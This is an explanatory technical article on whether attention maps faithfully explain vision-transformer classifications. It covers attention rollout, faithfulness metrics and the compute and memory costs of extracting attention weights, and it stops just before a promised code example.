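# Attention maps as explanations of vision transformers: what they cost and whether they show the evidence used

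## How a vision transformer uses attention, and what a faithful explanation is

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information across the vectors through an operation called attention. For every pair of vectors, the model computes a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one vector's content goes into the other. Since each vector starts out as a known patch of the picture, people can display these weights over the image as a heatmap, called an attention map. Attention maps have become a common way to explain what a ViT based its classification on, in medical imaging among other fields, but researchers disagree about whether they explain it at all. The disagreement depends on how the weights arise, how people turn them into a map, and what would make that map a correct explanation.

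### From an image to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in several sizes. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, divides a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, called a patch token, that also has 768 entries. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because attention by itself takes no account of where in the picture a token came from.

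The model adds one more vector to the 196, the class token, written [CLS], which starts from the same learned values for every image and does not correspond to any patch. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each of which updates every token. At the end, a classifier (a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model) computes one score per class from only the final vector of the class token. Anything in the photograph that affects the prediction must therefore reach the class token, and attention is the only operation in the model that moves content from one token to another.

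The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the first transformer for machine translation. Three learned linear maps produce three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, its own included, and a high dot product means a good match. Values carry the content that the tokens pass on. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the weights are

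A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and the result for any one token is a weighted sum of the value vectors,

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

where αᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is that token's value vector. The softmax exponentiates the match scores and divides by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. If a token had only three others to draw on, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The divisor √d, with d the length of a query, keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it long vectors would produce large dot products and push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

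For 197 tokens, A is a 197 × 197 table of weights. Each row corresponds to a token receiving information, and each column to a token providing it. Every row sums to 1 regardless of the image, so a weight is large only relative to the other weights in its row.

Each layer of ViT-B/16 does all this 12 times in parallel. Each of these attention heads has its own query, key and value maps and works with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end into 768 numbers again and mixes them with one more linear map. Twelve layers of 12 heads make 144 tables, or about 5.6 million attention weights, for one photograph. The heads differ a good deal in how far across the image they attend. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this distance and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. In the second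 half of the network, most heads attended widely.

Attention is only half of a layer. Leaving out a normalisation step before each half, a layer computes

z′ = z + attention(z)

z_new = z′ + MLP(z′)

where z stands for the tokens as they enter. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that widens each token to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it to 768 again, one token at a time. The "z +" and "z′ +" terms are skip connections: a token keeps what it already had, and attention and the MLP add to it. An attention weight thus describes one ingredient of an update. It contains no information about how large the value vector was, how much the token had accumulated before, or what the MLP did afterwards, and this is why a weight can mislead as a measure of contribution.

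### From attention weights to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap uses only the last layer, layer 12. In that layer, the class token's row is the only row of each head's attention table that can affect the prediction, because the other 196 rows update patch tokens that no later step uses. The map averages the class token's row over the 12 heads and drops the first entry, the class token's attention to itself. The remaining 196 numbers form a 14 × 14 grid, which is enlarged to 224 × 224 so that each number covers the 16 × 16 pixels of its patch. This method needs the attention weights, which the fastest GPU code for attention never stores.

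*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) made maps of this kind famous. Caron and colleagues trained ViTs on unlabeled images, using a method they named DINO, and displayed the class token's last-layer attention for each head. The bright areas closely followed the outlines of objects. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), a survey, describes averaging these maps across heads and adds that thresholding the result already yields a usable segmentation mask. The networks had never learned to name a class, so clean object outlines can appear even when there is no classification decision to explain. Caron and colleagues also found that the outlines emerged less clearly in ViTs trained with labels, which is how classifiers are ordinarily trained.

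A large last-layer attention weight on a token need not mean that the pixels in its original patch mattered. By layer 12, the token that began as the patch in row 3, column 5 has taken in content from other patches in each of the eleven earlier layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a method for tracing this content back through all the layers.

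They start from the skip connection. If attention adds A·z to a token table z, the result is z + Az = (A + I)z, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing by 2 makes the rows sum to 1 again. After averaging A over the heads, one multiplies layer upon layer:

R_l = ½(A_l + I)R_{l−1}, with R_0 = I

The entry in row i and column j of R_l estimates what share of token i after layer l comes from input token j. The class token's row of R for the last layer becomes the heatmap, after the same dropping, reshaping and enlarging as before.

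A model with three tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Call the tokens the class token, patch a and patch b, and let the first layer have these weights, listed in that order:

| Receiving token | Row of A₁ | Row of R₁ = ½(A₁ + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Patch a | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Patch b | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

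In the second layer let the class token's weights be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Last-layer attention stops at this point and shows patch b three times as bright as patch a. Rollout first mixes in the identity, which turns the row into 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and then multiplies it into R₁:

- class token: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46
- patch a: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29
- patch b: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

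Patch a is now the brighter one. The three terms in its sum correspond to three routes its content could take to the class token. The content could enter the class token in layer 1 and stay there (0.12), stay in its own position until layer 2 and enter then (0.08), or move into patch b first and reach the class token from there (0.09). Last-layer attention assigns the third route to patch b. The 0.46 is the share from the class token's own starting values, which contain no information from the image, and the heatmap leaves it out.

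Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text by training a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time and ranked them by how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 test sentences, the average rank correlation with that ranking was 0.29 for the class token's final-layer weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model for judging the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both maps with gradients instead of blanking. The correlations were 0.09 for the final-layer weights and 0.13 for rollout, too low for either map to be of much use. They advised caution because rollout treats attention weights as the whole flow of information. The halves in the formula are also an assumption, since they give the old content and the attention output equal shares in every layer, whatever their actual sizes.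 *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the model's hidden vectors.

How the heads are combined also changes the map, sometimes drastically. In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) computed rollout for a ViT that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19, other infections and healthy lungs. With averaged heads, the map highlighted nearly the whole X-ray. When they took the maximum over heads and discarded the lowest 99% of values, only a few compact spots remained. Their complexity score, which counts how many values exceed a threshold, fell from 0.93 to 0.16. A viewer would probably have trusted the second map more, but its correlation with the model's actual response to hidden regions was about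 the same, at 0.10 compared with 0.11.

Both constructions give class-agnostic maps. The heatmap is the same for "cat" and "dog" because the computation uses no class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about rollout in a study of factory images. Both constructions also need a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a ViT classifies about as well when it averages its patch tokens instead, and many later designs omit the class token. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared eight image models in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and could compute rollout only for ViT-B/16.

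### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a hospital trains a ViT to recognise malignant breast lesions, and most of the malignant scans in its training data come from one machine, which prints a small mark in the corner. The model learns to use the mark. It assigns a new scan from that machine a 0.90 probability of being malignant, and the attention map is brightest over the lesion, which the radiologist finds convincing. When a technician covers the lesion, the probability drops only to 0.88. When the technician covers the mark instead, it drops to 0.35.

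The map in this invented case is plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A heatmap is faithful if its bright regions are the ones that drove the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. It also notes that a map may overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was preprocessed, whatever evidence the model used.

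A map that highlighted the scanner mark would have looked absurd, but it would have been faithful. Poolpol and colleagues call a faithful map clinically uninformative when the model relies on such confounders. That is true for a doctor who wants to know about the patient, but the map is very useful to whoever must decide whether the hospital should use the model, because it shows that the model relies on a confounder.

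Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge a map's faithfulness by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. They add that agreement with human annotations, such as a doctor's outline of a lesion, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Vaswani and colleagues had suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs testing, even when the explanation comes from part of the model itself, and they give attention as their example.

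They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a critic can always find such a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. Even then, faithfulness has to be measured indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, stresses that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

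### Deletion and insertion scores

The usual proxy for a heatmap's faithfulness is a systematic version of the technician's experiment. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two scores. For the deletion score, one removes pixels or patches from the image, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, reruns the model after each step, and plots its probability for the class against the share removed. The score is the area under that curve. If the heatmap marks the evidence the model used, the probability drops early and the area is small. For the insertion score, one starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the brightest parts first, so a good map gives an early rise and a large area.

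The hospital's scan might produce the following curves, in steps of 49 patches, for a heatmap centred on the mark and another centred on the lesion:

| Test and heatmap | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, mark first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Deletion, lesion first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, mark first | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
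| Insertion, lesion first | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two end points. For the first row that is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.225 + 0.125 + 0.10) = 0.26. The heatmap on the mark does better on both scores, and calculating them requires no judgement about what a tumour looks like.

A method's score means little without others to compare it with, and a few methods recur as baselines. One is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of a chosen class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting map changes with the chosen class. Researchers devised Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, the older type of image model, and apply it to ViTs by arranging the patch tokens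 in their grid.

Perturbation methods change parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes, without looking inside the model. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records the drop in the class score at each position. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their two scores, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model, usually linear, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, then uses that model to estimate the importance of each region.

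Real differences between methods are much smaller than those in the table. Using ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion scores of 0.727 and 0.677. With margins this small, the details of the test matter. Removing a patch means putting something in its place, and the replacement can also act as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas as a balloon. They used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred background for insertion.

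Ranking patches one by one also assumes that their contributions are roughly independent. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind all heatmaps, but do not endorse it. If the scanner printed its mark in two corners and either mark was enough for the model's prediction, covering one would not change the prediction. A map that correctly showed the first mark would therefore get no credit for it until the second was covered too.

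Anyone who wants to use an attention map as an explanation therefore needs to know how much computation the map takes, compared with methods that need gradients or thousands of extra runs. They also need to know whether its bright patches are the evidence the model's prediction depended on.

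## Why reading out the attention map takes so little computation

When ordinary attention code runs a ViT, each head computes a 197 × 197 table of weights, writes it to memory and multiplies it by the value vectors. The weights already exist when the model outputs a class, so a program that draws a heatmap only has to copy the ones it needs, average them over the heads and enlarge the resulting grid. Nishankar and colleagues copied them with forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a given layer runs and can save what the layer computed without changing it. This works only if the code stores the weights, which fused attention kernels do not.

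### Counting the operations

A convenient unit for this work is the multiply-add, one multiplication together with one addition. Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes m × n × p of them. With N = 197 tokens of D = 768 numbers each, one layer of ViT-B/16 needs:

- 4ND² = 465 million for the query, key and value maps and the linear map that mixes the heads
- 8ND² = 930 million for the MLP's two linear maps, from D to 4D numbers per token and back
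- 2N²D = 60 million for the match scores QKᵀ and the weighted sums of the value vectors

The twelve layers together come to 17.4 billion, and the patch embedding and the classifier raise the total to about 17.6 billion. Attention in the narrow sense, the last item on the list, makes up only 4% of that total. Linear operations also took a significant part of the running time when Li, Paolieri and Golubchik (2026) timed 190 ViTs on phones for *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices*.

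A last-layer map uses the class token's row from each of the 12 heads in layer 12, or 2,364 numbers. Averaging the rows across heads takes about 2,000 additions. Enlarging the 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 with bilinear interpolation takes about 200,000 multiply-adds, because each of the 50,176 pixels is a weighted average of four neighbouring values. Both are negligible next to the 17.6 billion multiply-adds in the model's forward pass.

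Rollout uses all 144 tables, whose 5.6 million weights take up 11 MB at 16 bits each. Averaging them over the heads takes about 5 million additions and leaves one 197 × 197 matrix per layer. Multiplying the twelve matrices together takes eleven products, each requiring 197³ = 7.6 million multiply-adds, or 84 million in all.

Most of those 84 million multiply-adds are unnecessary, because the heatmap uses only the class token's row of the final product. A program can start with that row in layer 12, multiply it by the matrix of layer 11, multiply the result by the matrix of layer 10, and continue down to layer 1. Each step multiplies a row of 197 numbers by a matrix, which takes 197² = 38,809 multiply-adds, so the eleven steps take 0.43 million. The heatmap is the same, because the grouping of the factors does not affect a matrix product. The earlier three-token example used this shortcut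 when it multiplied the row 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 by R₁ without computing the other two rows.

| Step | Operations | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass of ViT-B/16 | 17.6 billion | 100% |
| Rollout with full matrices | 84 million | 0.5% |
| Averaging the heads in all layers | 5 million | 0.03% |
| Rollout with the class token's row only | 0.43 million | 0.002% |
| Enlarging the map to 224 × 224 | 0.2 million | 0.001% |

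These counts leave out the time spent moving data, which is substantial for ViTs. When Li and colleagues raised the memory speed of a Pixel 4 phone from its lowest setting to its highest, 75% of the ViTs became more than 3.4 times as fast, compared with 28% of the convolutional networks. When they raised the processor's clock speed by a similar factor, 89% of the ViTs sped up by less than a factor of two. Memory traffic is therefore often the bottleneck, and rollout adds proportionally more memory traffic than arithmetic. ViT-B/16 has to read about 86 million parameters, or 172 MB at 16 bits. The attention weights for rollout add 11 MB, or 6% of that, while a last-layer map needs less than 5 kB.

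Some maps built from the attention weights take a lot of computation, even though the model has already computed the weights. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout. It treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the greatest amount that could flow from each patch to the class token. For ViT-B/16, this means solving a separate optimisation problem for each of the 196 patches, on a network with about 466,000 pipes between tokens. Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, left attention flow out of their experiments on this model because it took too much computation.

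### Comparing methods by passes through the model

For most other heatmaps, the main computation is running the model again, forwards or backwards. Gradient methods need a backward pass, which starts from a class score and works back through the layers to find how a small change at each point would alter the score. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, estimate that a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. The factor of two comes from training, where the backward pass has two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's inputs and one for the gradient of its parameters. A heatmap does not need the parameter gradients, so careful code can skip them. Grad-CAM can also stop the backward pass at the late layer whose features it uses.

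The figures in the table below include the pass that makes the prediction. The table also includes three methods not yet described. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of a class score, so the map is specific to that class. AttnLRP follows the class score backwards through the network and uses fixed rules to divide it among the inputs of each operation. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between a blank image and the real one.

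| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Rough cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention, rollout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel square moved 4 pixels at a time | 2,810 | 0 | 2,810 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,001 | 0 | 4,001 |

The settings in the last three rows are examples, and the amount of computation varies greatly with them. Moving the occluding square 16 pixels at a time instead of 4 would cut the passes from 2,810 to 197 but produce a coarser map. LIME needs hundreds or thousands of passes, depending on how many altered copies of the image it uses.

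The altered copies do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process many of them at once, and elapsed time grows more slowly than the number of passes. Processing them together does not reduce the total computation. A RISE map from 4,000 masks takes about 70 trillion multiply-adds on ViT-B/16, and a device without spare parallel capacity has to process the copies more or less in sequence.

Another option is to train a second network to produce heatmaps directly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained one to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores for a fixed ViT-B/16. Each map takes one forward pass through this second network, which has more than three times as many parameters as the classifier. This took 16 ms on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU, compared with 13.6 seconds for MDA, which searches for the best ranking of patches separately for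 each image.

Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs and has to be repeated for each new classifier. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that the explainer saves enough time to offset its training after about 1,200 maps compared with MDA, and after 14,000 and 19,000 maps compared with two faster perturbation methods. They count elapsed hours. In GPU-hours, these numbers would be about four times as high, because training used four GPUs. Compared with last-layer attention or rollout, the explainer never offsets its training time, because it has to run a second network for every image.

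### Measured times

The table gives the time per heatmap in milliseconds. Ayyar et al. and Schinagl et al. timed their methods on ViT-B/16. Nishankar et al. used an unspecified NVIDIA GPU and averaged most of their times over eight models.

| Method | Ayyar and colleagues, NVIDIA A40 | Nishankar and colleagues, NVIDIA GPU | Schinagl and colleagues, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 11 | 41.0 (ViT-B/16 only) | – |
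| Grad-CAM | 32 | 26.5 | 14 |
| AttnLRP | 90 | 57.4 (ViT-B/16 only) | – |
| Integrated gradients | – | 479.6 | 251 |
| RISE | – | 669.9 | – |
| LIME | – | 1,488.1 | – |
| Occlusion | – | 11,011.1 | – |

Ayyar and colleagues timed seven methods on an A40, a data-centre GPU, and report times per image without a batch size. The two methods that need only a forward pass were the fastest, with rollout taking 11 ms and their own filtered version of it 12 ms. The filtered version multiplies each head's attention tables separately, which takes about a billion multiply-adds, twelve times as many as ordinary rollout. It took about 1 ms longer, no more than the spread of the measurements, so the matrix products evidently account for very little of rollout's 11 ms.

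Grad-CAM took 2.9 times as long as rollout, close to the factor of 3 that the pass count predicts. AttnLRP took 8 times as long as rollout, twice the predicted factor of 4. An older relative of AttnLRP, which combines the same kind of backward rules with gradients of the attention weights, took 182 ms although it needs the same number of passes. Backward rules of this kind replace the standard, heavily optimised backward pass, which probably explains much of the difference. Ayyar and colleagues also give theoretical estimates, in which AttnLRP needs less computation than rollout, the reverse of what they measured, because the estimates treat a whole pass through the model as a single constant step.

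In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout took 41.0 ms on ViT-B/16, while Grad-CAM took an average of 26.5 ms across eight models, which have between 9 and 88 million parameters and are mostly smaller than ViT-B/16. Because the models differ, these times don't refute the arithmetic, and Nishankar and colleagues call the rollout time indicative and not strictly comparable. The only other method they timed on ViT-B/16 alone was AttnLRP, which was slower than rollout.

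The 41.0 ms also includes the forward pass. A GPU that performs ten trillion multiply-adds per second would finish full rollout's 84 million in less than 10 microseconds, so nearly all of the measured time must have gone into running the model, saving the weights through the hooks, and the software's fixed overhead for starting each operation.

In the same benchmark, a plain gradient map took 31.9 ms, while SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over several noisy copies of the image and so needs more computation, took 20.9 ms. Differences of 10 or 20 ms therefore reflect the software and the measuring procedure at least as much as the method. Occlusion took eleven seconds, more than 250 times as long as rollout, and no plausible overhead would account for that difference.

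### Total time and added time

Someone adding heatmaps to a working classifier needs to know how much longer a prediction takes with a heatmap than without one. The totals above include the prediction itself, so they can understate how much the methods differ in added time. If, for example, 10 of the 11 ms that Ayyar and colleagues measured for rollout went into the prediction, then rollout added 1 ms and Grad-CAM added 22 ms. Grad-CAM's added time would be 22 times rollout's, although its total is only 3 times as long. The real added times are unknown because neither Ayyar and colleagues nor Nishankar and colleagues list the time for a prediction alone in their timing tables.

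Total times for whole experiments show even less about the computation each method needs. In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, one set of runs on a ViT took 59 minutes with raw attention, 57 with rollout and 48 with Grad-CAM. These runs include much besides making the maps, so the totals don't show that Grad-CAM is the only one of the three that needs a backward pass.

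Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, measured how much time processing a heatmap adds to the forward pass. They classified photographs of skin lesions with a small convolutional network and built 67 variants of a heatmap from the same forward pass, for instance by thresholding or shrinking a basic map. A batch of 16 images took 43 to 45 ms. In the examples they list, processing the basic map further added between 0.005 and 0.2 ms. The time for the unmodified map varied by 2 ms between series of measurements, ten times the largest of these additions. Dehghani and colleagues did not run the timings on the intended microcontroller, and their basic map came from convolutional features instead of attention. But much the same applies to a ViT, where rearranging the numbers takes almost no time once the forward pass has produced them.

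Added time matters most on edge devices, such as phones, cameras and network equipment, which process data where it is produced. No one seems to have measured yet how much time an attention heatmap adds to a ViT on such a device. The closest substitute is a mobile-network study, *XAI-on-RAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025), which predicted data throughput using a small recurrent network with an attention layer over the five most recent time steps. The model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a large data-centre GPU that also processed the radio signals and is far more powerful than a phone.

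A prediction without any explanation took 5.3 ms, including 0.2 ms for communication. The attention layer added 0.1 ms. Processing its five weights and formatting them as an explanation took six times as long, 0.6 ms, which brought the total to 5.9 ms. Using integrated gradients with five steps alongside attention raised the total to 8.1 ms. SHAP, a perturbation method that estimates each input's contribution from runs with different subsets of the inputs, would have raised it to about 20 ms with 16 samples. Attention was the fastest of the three methods but also the least faithful in Basaran and Dressler's tests.

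Work outside the network can take a substantial share of the time on small devices. In *EdgeVTP* (2026), which predicts trajectories on embedded hardware, steps such as building a graph of neighbouring objects and evaluating curves took 25% to 35% of the total time. Drawing a heatmap also happens outside the network. Laying the map over a 12-megapixel photograph, instead of the 224 × 224 version the model received, takes about 48 million multiply-adds for bilinear interpolation alone, over a hundred times as many as carrying the class token's row through all the layers.

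Transferring the map can take longer still. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, the complete set of attention weights would take 0.9 seconds to send. An uncompressed colour heatmap of 224 × 224 pixels would take 12 ms, about as long as the whole rollout measurement on the A40. The 196 averaged weights behind that heatmap fit into 392 bytes and would take 0.03 ms, not counting the link's latency. A device can therefore avoid most of the transfer time by sending only these weights and having the computer that displays the image draw the heatmap.

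## When the map does cost time or memory

Popular software now runs ViTs with fused attention kernels by default. These GPU programs carry out all the steps of attention in one go and do not store the weights that an attention map needs. To get a map, users must either switch to slower code or compute some of the weights again. This adds a millisecond or two for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, but it can take several extra gigabytes of memory for large images.

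### How FlashAttention avoids storing the weights

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known fused kernel, designed around the fact that GPUs compute much faster than they move data. An NVIDIA A100 has 40 or 80 GB of main memory, which transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 kB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. Ordinary attention code computes the match scores QKᵀ and writes them to main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the value vectors. Each of these four transfers moves a table with one entry for every pair of tokens.

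FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit into on-chip memory and finishes all the work on one pair of tiles before it loads the next. The softmax makes this difficult, because it divides by a sum over the whole row, and that sum is unknown until the last tile has arrived. The kernel gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ), and the weighted sum of the value vectors before division (o). When a tile with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ arrives, the kernel computes

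m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ ← e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′)

o ← e^(m−m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′) vⱼ

and m′ takes the place of m. The factor e^(m−m′) corrects the earlier totals if the new tile contains a larger score. After the last tile the output is o/ℓ. This is the form in FlashAttention-2, a later version. The original divides after every tile and reaches the same result.

Suppose the earlier row, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, has the single numbers 1, 5 and 10 as its value vectors. The first tile holds the tokens with scores 1 and 0, and the second holds the token with score 2.

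| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 1 | 1.37 | 8.68 |
| Earlier totals corrected for the new maximum | 2 | 0.50 | 3.19 |
| After the second tile | 2 | 1.50 | 4.19 |

The output is 4.19/1.50 = 2.79, the same as the ordinary formula gives, 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 5 + 0.090 × 10. But the kernel never computed the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For the first tile it computed 1 and 0.37, relative to a maximum that turned out to be too low, and discarded them after adding them to the totals.

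Besides the output, the kernel writes one number per row to main memory, L = m + ln ℓ, which is 2.41 in this example. The weight of a token with score s can then be recovered as e^(s−L). Training needs the weights again in the backward pass, and Dao and colleagues recompute them tile by tile because that is faster than reading them from memory. For the attention in GPT-2, a language model, with 1,024 tokens, their kernel took 75 billion operations for a forward and backward pass, compared with 67 billion for ordinary code. It still finished in 7.3 ms instead of 41.7 ms because memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB.

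### What current software returns

Two software libraries determine what most people get when they extract attention weights from a ViT. One is PyTorch, whose attention layer has a setting called need_weights. The setting is on by default, so the layer returns the weights, averaged over the heads unless the user requests them for each head separately. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* documentation recommends turning the setting off for the best performance, but the layer then returns no weights. A forward hook cannot recover them, because it can only save a layer's inputs and outputs.

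The other is Hugging Face's Transformers library, which offers several interchangeable implementations of attention. The "eager" implementation is ordinary code that stores the full matrix. SDPA, the default for ViTs, calls a PyTorch function that picks the fastest implementation available for the GPU. In a forum thread titled *Attentions not returned from transformers ViT model when using output_attentions=True*, a user requested attention weights from a ViT-B/16 and got "None" for each of its twelve layers. Passing the request in a different place made no difference, but loading the model with eager attention solved the problem. The thread links the behaviour to version 4.41, and a report on Hugging Face's issue list from 23 May 2024 describes the same problem.

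Version 5 keeps the same division. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends* page for version 5.12, an attention function returns its output and, optionally, the weights, and one command switches a loaded model between implementations. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT)* page for version 5.9 is easy to misread on this point, because it states that the weights are returned whenever `output_attentions=True` and doesn't mention that the implementation matters, while its own example loads the model with SDPA.

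A bug can also cause an empty result. In version 5, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, returned no attention weights because its code failed to pass them on from an inner component. The code change *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected this error. A program that draws attention maps should therefore select eager attention explicitly and check that it has received the weights.

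### How much slower eager attention is

A Korean edition of Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT)* compares eager attention with SDPA for ViT-B/16 on an A100. With one image at a time, the model took 7 ms with eager attention and 6 ms with SDPA, and with batches of two, four or eight images it took 8 ms and 6 ms. The model therefore took 17% to 33% longer with eager attention. For DeiT, a ViT of the same size trained with a different method, the code change *add sdpa to ViT* lists 8 to 9 ms for eager attention and 6 ms for SDPA.

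These times are rounded to whole milliseconds, so the true difference for a single image could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 ms. The benchmark used 32-bit numbers, which FlashAttention does not support, so PyTorch must have used another implementation. The difference may not be the same at 16 bits. Memory traffic probably explains little of the difference, because moving the attention weights of all twelve layers four times comes to about 90 MB at 32 bits, which takes an A100 roughly 0.05 ms. More likely, most of the difference comes from starting several separate operations in each layer instead of one.

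A comparison of explanation methods can easily miss this slowdown. If a researcher runs every method on eager code, rollout appears to add only the time for its own arithmetic. In a deployed system that would otherwise use a fused kernel, rollout also slows attention by a millisecond or two. Grad-CAM avoids this slowdown because it doesn't use the attention weights and fused kernels support the backward pass. Even so, an attention map is still faster to compute at this image size. Ayyar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM taking 21 ms longer than rollout.

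### Large images

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, or 4,097 tokens with the class token. Each head's table has 16.8 million weights. The 12 heads of a layer have 201 million, which take up 0.40 GB at 16 bits, and all 12 layers take up 4.8 GB. At 224 × 224 pixels, the total is 11 MB. Making the sides of the image 4.6 times as long therefore increases the memory needed for the weights about 430 times. The larger image's weights take up 28 times as much memory as the model's parameters. A batch of eight of these larger images would need 39 GB for attention weights, almost all the memory of the smaller A100.

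The model also runs more slowly. Four transfers of 0.40 GB in each of twelve layers add up to 19 GB per image, which takes an A100 10 to 13 ms at full memory speed. Attention in the narrow sense also rises from 4% of the model's multiply-adds at 224 pixels to 47% at 1024 pixels, where a slower attention implementation therefore affects nearly half of the arithmetic.

A program can save some memory even with eager attention. Rollout uses only the average over the heads, so the program can average each layer's tables as soon as the layer has run and then delete the originals. The twelve averaged tables take up 0.4 GB, and one layer's full set temporarily takes up another 0.4 GB. Asking the library for all attention weights and averaging them at the end requires 4.8 GB.

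### Recomputing only the class token's row

A last-layer map needs only the class token's row from each head in layer 12, and that row depends only on the class token's query and the keys of all tokens. A program can leave the fused kernel in place, save the queries and keys as they enter it, and compute that one row again:

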